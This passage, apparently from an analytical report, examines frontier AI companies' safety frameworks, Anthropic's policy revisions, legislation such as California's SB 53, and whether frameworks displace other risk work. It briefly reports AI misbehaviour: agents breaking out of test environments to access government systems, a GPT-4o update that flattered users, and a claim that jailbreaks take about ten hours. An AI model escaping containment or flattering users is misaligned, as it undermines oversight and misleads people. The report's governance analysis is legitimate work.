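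They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also point out that Anthropic could easily have made some promises whatever its rivals did, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of safety staff or requiring its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain level of ability.

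Zvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future agreements. A commenter on Karnofsky's post writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Outsiders cannot check most of those conversations, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The commenter also questions the policy's main success, because he believes that anyone can jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a weapons project. He adds that he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

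Karnofsky is mainly concerned with the downsides of keeping a bad promise, while his critics worry about what happens once everyone knows that a promise can be dropped. Changing the policy took Karnofsky about a year, and changes need the approval of Anthropic's board. But the people who approve a change work for the company or sit on its board, so a regulator cannot treat the framework as a fixed limit on risk.

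### Whether Anthropic became more candid

Karnofsky predicted that honesty would be easier once it no longer carried such severe consequences. One test of this prediction is the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's old policy, which a model would reach when it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

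Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, rather than researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. An outsider tracking how close the company was to the threshold therefore had to follow three definitions in five months.

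On 5 November METR published an unusually well-informed outside check, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

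This fits Karnofsky's prediction. He believed the old policy would have forced a pause or slowdown after such a declaration. Under the new one, Anthropic made it without waiting for a released model that clearly qualified. But a company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose bad news, and METR's review had made it awkward to say nothing. The facts had also changed. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If METR is right about the July models, Anthropic may have made even this less consequential declaration nearly four months late.

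Outsiders can't settle that question, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster.

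On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the fear that Anthropic would not stop without the old promise. However, a pause in general release need not slow the development of models or their use inside the company, where automated research would take place. If Anthropic believes it has a clear lead, its own policy may require a delay. Otherwise the pause is voluntary, and the company can end it at any time. A reviewer should ask Anthropic what its conditions for resuming are and when it wrote them down.

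### Twelve frameworks on one scale

Several groups have rated developers' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. For each framework and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute individual judgements. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

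| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column combines the highest marks that any company received on each criterion, and no single company achieved these scores. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent overall, almost three times the median. It would gain most in governance, where other industries have well-tested methods to borrow. The median company scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, because no company does it well by these criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would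 accept.

The criteria come from a single proposal, Siméon Campos and colleagues' framework, which pairs measures of danger with measures of control. Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the proposal and the study. A company could lose marks for following Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds. The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether staff follow it. They are better for finding gaps than for deciding which company is safest. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0.

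Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Unless a company publishes a log of changes and its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic does publish a log, which shows several commitments becoming looser before version 3.0:

- In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, having completed the latest round three days late. It said that the shorter interval led to rushed work.
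- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one, which it said would add unnecessary complexity.
- In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It activated that level in the same month. Its reason was that the dangers in question did not depend much on such people stealing a model.

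The reason for the longer interval is persuasive, because better tests every six months may reveal more than poor ones every three. The change on insiders deserves more scrutiny because of its timing. When a company relaxes a requirement shortly before it has to meet it, an auditor should ask who proposed the change, what the company already knew about its ability to comply, and whether it tightened anything else to compensate.

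### Laws that refer to frameworks

Governments have begun to build laws around companies' safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to implement and publish them, despite the US federal government's opposition to state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the first state law of its kind aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks, also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report certain incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice and giving its framework to the European Commission's AI Office.

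| | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | The attorney general can investigate, but there is no routine check | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
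| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, which must define its criteria and justify them | The AI Office | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |

Illinois's S.B. 315 follows the same approach but adds outside audits. These address a weakness that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identifies in California, which has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI followed that pattern, since it concerns a break-in that the victim had made public. But if a company's framework says that staff will respond to a serious alert within an hour, an audit against that framework can only check whether they do. To conclude that an hour is too long,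 the auditor needs a standard that the company did not write.

Holding companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague commitments. A developer risks a fine if it promises to halt training at a particular test score and then carries on, but it risks very little if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures". Stelling and colleagues found such language in most frameworks, especially for major steps such as pausing development. They also note that what counts as a violation in California remains unclear.

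A company's best-known framework may not be the one that has legal force. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic can therefore weaken a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations. A regulator relying on a promise should first check which document contains it.

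### Entrenching weak practice or raising it

One prediction is that such laws will entrench weak company practice. Karnofsky's experience partly supports this. He observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody yet does, and that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Lawfare likewise describes California's duties as formalising what a few developers did voluntarily. If lawmakers copy current practice, the law may have the same gaps, including the lack of a limit on risk.

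The law might instead pull companies towards established risk management. Lawfare also points out that SB 53 requires developers that had not followed best practice to be transparent. The EU goes further by requiring companies to define their criteria for accepting risk, an area in which all twelve frameworks scored badly. A company can still choose lenient or vague criteria, so the effect will depend on whether the AI Office rejects them.

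Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, months before California passed SB 53, so the law cannot have been the original cause. The rewrite's timing, less than two months after the law took effect, is therefore not good evidence of entrenchment. SB 53 also did not prevent the change. A large developer that materially changes the framework the law requires must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes a retreat easier to see but does not prohibit it.

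Both predictions may be right about different companies. The laws raise the minimum by requiring companies without a framework to write one and companies that have incidents to report them. They give the leading companies little reason to promise more and some incentive to cut back their commitments. Scoring the same companies again in 2027 would test this, with Stelling and colleagues' scores as the baseline. If the lowest scores had risen and the highest had fallen, the laws would probably have made companies more alike without bringing them much closer to aviation's risk management. Higher scores for defining acceptable risk would be better evidence that the laws had strengthened practice.

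In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) recognise that responding too early could entrench ineffective policies, and they see the law as a way to collect evidence for better ones. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The approach will work only if officials use what they learn to tighten the rules. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including one writer now at Anthropic, one adviser now at OpenAI, and another writer now at the Californian office that receives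 incident reports.

In a report published eight days later, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, a decision that California leaves to companies. The first gap it lists in Britain's arrangements is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee also wants independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

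The two reports disagree less than this suggests. Officials can check whether a company's monitoring works before deciding how much risk is acceptable, so verification can start now. But to order a company to stop, they need a risk limit, or at least a legal duty that the company has breached. A government that waits for perfect estimates before setting a limit leaves the decision to the company in the meantime.

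### Whether voluntary rules hold back public ones

Voluntary frameworks might also crowd out public regulation by convincing people that they no longer need it. The best experimental evidence for this comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

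Frontier AI resembles that case in that most leading developers have published frameworks. An official who hears that the whole industry has safety policies may well feel less urgency. But the experiments measured people's reactions to environmental programmes, and a shift in people's support doesn't always change the law.

Company frameworks have not prevented AI legislation. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all adopted rules after the first frameworks appeared, and lawmakers could draw on the frameworks when writing them. If the frameworks have crowded out regulation, they are more likely to have weakened the rules than to have stopped them. To prove that, a researcher would need to find a stronger requirement that officials dropped because companies already had frameworks, for instance by comparing drafts of a bill with companies' submissions and officials' stated reasons. In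 Washington, an obvious rival explanation is that the federal government worries about overregulation in general, as CSIS reports.

Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation since it founded AISI in 2023 and still has no law on frontier AI safety. This is consistent with voluntary cooperation crowding out regulation, but a government keen on economic growth might have delayed a law anyway. The committee values AISI's work, yet says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It also says that incidents such as agents breaking out of test environments and accessing government systems have damaged public trust. These failures seem to have made the committee more willing to support a law, although it can only recommend one. The government's reply will be better evidence,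 because if ministers reject statutory powers on the grounds that companies already give AISI access, voluntary cooperation will have helped to hold back public regulation.

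## Finding out whether other risk work is displaced

A framework may weaken the case for outside rules. It may also take people and money from other safety work inside the company. This is displacement if the company dropped that work because of the framework and the work would have reduced risk by more than the framework does.

A narrow framework does not by itself show that other risk work has been displaced. The company may handle the missing risks under another policy, or may never have meant to handle them. Never meaning to handle them would be a failing, but abolishing the framework would not correct it.

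### Sixty people and two risks

Suppose a developer has 60 safety staff and faces two risks, which it measures in the same units of expected harm. The framework covers risk A, which stands at 2 units, but not risk B, which stands at 4. The 60 staff can either cut A to 1.5 units or cut B to 2.

The developer's model reaches a threshold, and the framework requires the company to put all 60 people on risk A. Total risk is then 1.5 + 4, or 5.5 units. If they had worked on B, it would have been 2 + 2, or 4 units. An auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong, because the company has met its duty, but total risk is 1.5 units higher than it could have been. Ziosi and colleagues note that one purpose of risk management is to rank efforts to reduce risk, so that resources go where they do the most good. A threshold for A doesn't provide that ranking because it involves no comparison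 with B.

Whether the duty did harm depends on what the company would have done without it.

| What the company would have done without the duty | Total risk without the duty | Total risk with the duty | Effect of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the 60 on risk B | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 units worse |
| Put the 60 on a new product | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 units better |
| Put the 60 on risk B, but the duty makes it hire 60 more people for A | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 units better |

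An auditor who is unsure which of the first two rows applies can still calculate how likely displacement must be for the duty to do harm on average. If there was a 25 per cent chance that the staff would have worked on B, and they would otherwise have worked on the product, the expected total without the duty is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5, which is the same as the total with it. The duty does harm on average only if the chance was higher than 25 per cent.

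The comparison also depends on disputed estimates. If A is a catastrophe that has never happened, the estimate of 0.5 units could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If the true figure were 2 units, the two uses of the staff would be equally good. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether a transfer was displacement. New evidence, such as the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, can also change the estimate for A, and the company should then be free to reassign its staff.

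### What frameworks leave out

Developers typically monitor two to four kinds of risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The usual ones are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. Bengio and colleagues report that a minority of frameworks add others, such as discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Most frameworks barely address reliability, users' mental health, or what other businesses do with a model.

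Few developers explain why they exclude a risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, score above 10 per cent for documenting their reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but don't explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them.

Capability thresholds contribute to this displacement. Ziosi and colleagues point out that criteria based on a model's capabilities are poorly suited to risks that its performance does not reveal, such as those to fundamental rights. A test can show whether a model can write malicious code, but not whether an employer will use it to sort job applicants in a way that disadvantages older people, because that depends on the employer's data, instructions and checks.

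Developers handle some of the risks missing from their frameworks elsewhere. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but removed it in April 2025, saying it would address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. This may be a sensible division of work, or OpenAI may have lowered persuasion's priority without saying so. An auditor could find out by asking how many people worked on persuasion before and after the change, and whether a bad result can still delay a launch.

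Other risks reached users before the developer had a test for them. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI admitted that its release tests had not covered this, although some testers had felt that something was off. It promised to consider blocking launches over problems with reliability or personality. The gap was serious, but it would be evidence of displacement only if OpenAI had planned such a test and dropped it to work on weapons or hacking risks.

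Responsibility is hardest to trace when one company builds a product on another's model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the company building the product then becomes responsible for its safety, and that there is little or no published research on how widely or how well such companies use safeguards. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not business customers who connected to the model directly.

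A narrower scope can also be a deliberate division of labour. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they say the report complements other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. To judge whether this displaced anything, one would have to check whether the panel's coverage of those subjects is as good as the report's would have been.

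### What companies publish

The broadest figures on companies' research priorities also come from Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, using keywords and then a language model. They divided credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

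The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for keywords on eight high-risk subjects and found 67 company papers (4 per cent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 per cent). None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over teenagers allegedly harmed in this way.

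The table shows five of the eight subjects. The last two columns show the counts as shares of the 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers in the sample.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
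| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |

Strauss and colleagues also give a second, smaller set of totals, which would raise all these rates slightly without changing the pattern.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use. But universities, which have no capability thresholds to meet, devote only 6 per cent of their papers to these risks, so frameworks are unlikely to explain most of the neglect. If the companies had matched the universities' share, they would have published about 93 of these papers in more than five years instead of 67. Companies also devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. Wrong answers drive customers away, so companies have a reason to study them whatever their frameworks cover.

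The timing also weakens the case for blaming the frameworks. More than two-thirds of the period came before Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and the totals for these subjects combine all the years. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology centred on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but they argue for these causes without testing them. If a belief in existential risk led companies both to write frameworks and to choose certain research, the frameworks and the neglect would appear together even though neither caused the other.

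The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much risk work companies do. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies do every day. Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because it wanted to keep results from competitors. Strauss and colleagues list "addictive" and "persuasion" among their keywords but nothing on mental health, so they might not have counted a study of depression among chatbot users.

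In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, selected from nearly 2,800 candidates, and sorted them by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a model misclassify its inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an opinion piece about the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk. She warns that a focus on extinction does harm when it crowds out other research, but the review did not measure whether this had happened.

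The review is good evidence that worries about extinction had not taken over peer-reviewed safety research by late 2023. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of frameworks, because the search ended on 1 November 2023, weeks after the first one appeared. The search also left out most preprints, which AI companies often use to publish their work. One of its search terms was "robust", a word that engineers often use in papers about noisy data. The review would be most useful as a baseline. If somebody repeated the search for 2024 to 2026 and added company reports, they could see whether work on everyday faults had shrunk, and whether it had shrunk more in companies than in universities.

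### Staff, budgets and closed teams

Staff and budgets would be better evidence than papers, but outsiders mostly have to rely on pledges and news of reorganisations. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised amount. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and closed a second team, AGI Readiness, that October.

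A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded a fourth team, Preparedness, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had given its work to senior staff in existing teams. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

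Superalignment and Preparedness were both set up to deal with catastrophic risks, so their closures don't show that work on catastrophic risks displaces work on ordinary ones. They are better explained by products displacing safety work. Jan Leike, who had helped lead Superalignment, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Sam Altman has told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. If safety work loses staff mainly to products, the 60 people in the example would otherwise have gone to a product, and the duty to work on A would have lowered the total risk.

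Reorganisations are also hard to interpret because an organisation chart doesn't show whether people still do the same work. CTech reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration" of safety with research and model development. TNW considers this a serious argument, since a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. But after a restructuring, the same number of people might do the same work under new managers, or half of them might gradually move into product work without anyone announcing it.

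### Whether fear of catastrophe distracts people

Critics often make the broader claim that talk of human extinction distracts everyone from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news items about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third answered all three questions.

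Hoes and Gilardi found that people who had read about existential risks became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but found no consistent drop in their concern about immediate harms. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

The second experiment came closest to showing distraction. Reading about existential risks lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. In the first, the same kind of story made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause immediate harm.

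These large, preregistered experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such coverage do. They also provide little evidence about companies, because a person can worry about two risks at once, but the time an engineer spends on one risk isn't available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise an open question.

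*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps and finds several of them doubtful. In one version of the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. The paper also notes that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

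That observation suggests that displacement is most likely for risks that a developer has neither a duty nor a commercial reason to work on, such as discrimination in a recruitment tool that another business built on its model. The developer has a duty to work on the risks in its framework and a commercial reason to fix faults that its customers notice. The rejected applicants are not its customers and may never learn that a model was involved.

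### Protection that serves several risks

A company's work to meet a threshold can also reduce risks outside its framework. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra's tool use after finding that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. A monitor meant to detect unauthorised attacks could also catch an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake, if OpenAI sets it to look for such errors and has staff to respond.

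In the example, suppose that the work on A also removes 0.5 units of B. Total risk falls to 5, and the loss from displacement shrinks from 1.5 units to 1. To make up the whole loss, the work on A would have to remove 1.5 units of B, which is three-quarters of what the staff could remove by working on B directly.

Safeguards will vary a great deal in how much they help with other risks. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't help a teenager who has come to depend on a chatbot, although engineers may be able to reuse the filter's software. Karnofsky had a similar worry about the narrow security goal in Anthropic's old policy.

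Companies also monitor for harms that their frameworks don't cover. Strauss and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report that described recruitment fraud, malware and a network of fake accounts for political influence. Anthropic may have paid for some of the staff and software behind such reports because of its framework. But any company whose product attracts fraudsters needs to look for them, so the framework deserves credit only for what Anthropic would not have paid for without it. An auditor could settle this by checking when the company approved the monitoring, whose budget paid for it and what reason staff gave when they requested it.

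### Records to ask for

The companies hold most of the evidence needed to test for displacement. An auditor should ask for records from at least a year before the framework took effect, or before the company declared that a model had reached a threshold, and compare them with records from afterward.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A risk register that includes risks outside the framework | Who is responsible for each risk and how large the company thinks it is |
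| Staff time and computing power spent on each risk, month by month | Whether other work shrank, and when |
| Transfers between teams | Where the people went |
| Rejected requests for staff, money or computing power, with the reasons | What the company would otherwise have done |
| Test plans and launch decisions | Which tests the company shortened or dropped, and whether a risk outside the framework has ever delayed a launch |
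| Complaints, incidents and repair times | Whether users were worse off |

The rejected requests are the most useful of these, because they record what work somebody wanted to do and why it didn't happen. The stated reasons still need checking, because a manager who wanted to cut a team anyway may cite the framework, since nobody will argue with it. If product teams grew in the same month, the company had money and chose to spend it elsewhere.

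Staff transfer records can quickly give an auditor an upper limit on how many people frontier safety work has directly drawn from other risk work. Suppose a team that studies chatbots' effects on mental health shrinks from 50 people to 30 after the company declares that a model has reached a threshold for biological weapons. If the records show that 14 of the 20 who left moved to a new product and 6 to biological safeguards, the declaration can directly account for at most 6 of the departures. The auditor would then ask what those 6 had been working on, whether anyone took it over, and whether the company could have hired people for the biological work instead.

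A team's share of staff can be misleading when a company is growing fast. If the mental health team grows from 50 people out of 500 to 80 out of 1,600, its share halves even though it does more work. Whether 80 people are enough depends on the size of the problem. If the number of users has grown fourfold, each team member now covers two and a half times as many users as before.

Displacement alone doesn't justify dropping the duty, because the company may be able to hire more people or move some from product work. If it can't do either, its board should compare the two risks openly and record why it chose one over the other.

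Some companies won't have recorded staff time by risk. The auditor can still ask for a short statement on each risk the framework leaves out: who is responsible for it, what staff and computing power that person has, when the company last tested for it, and what result would delay a launch. She can ask again a year later and compare the answers.
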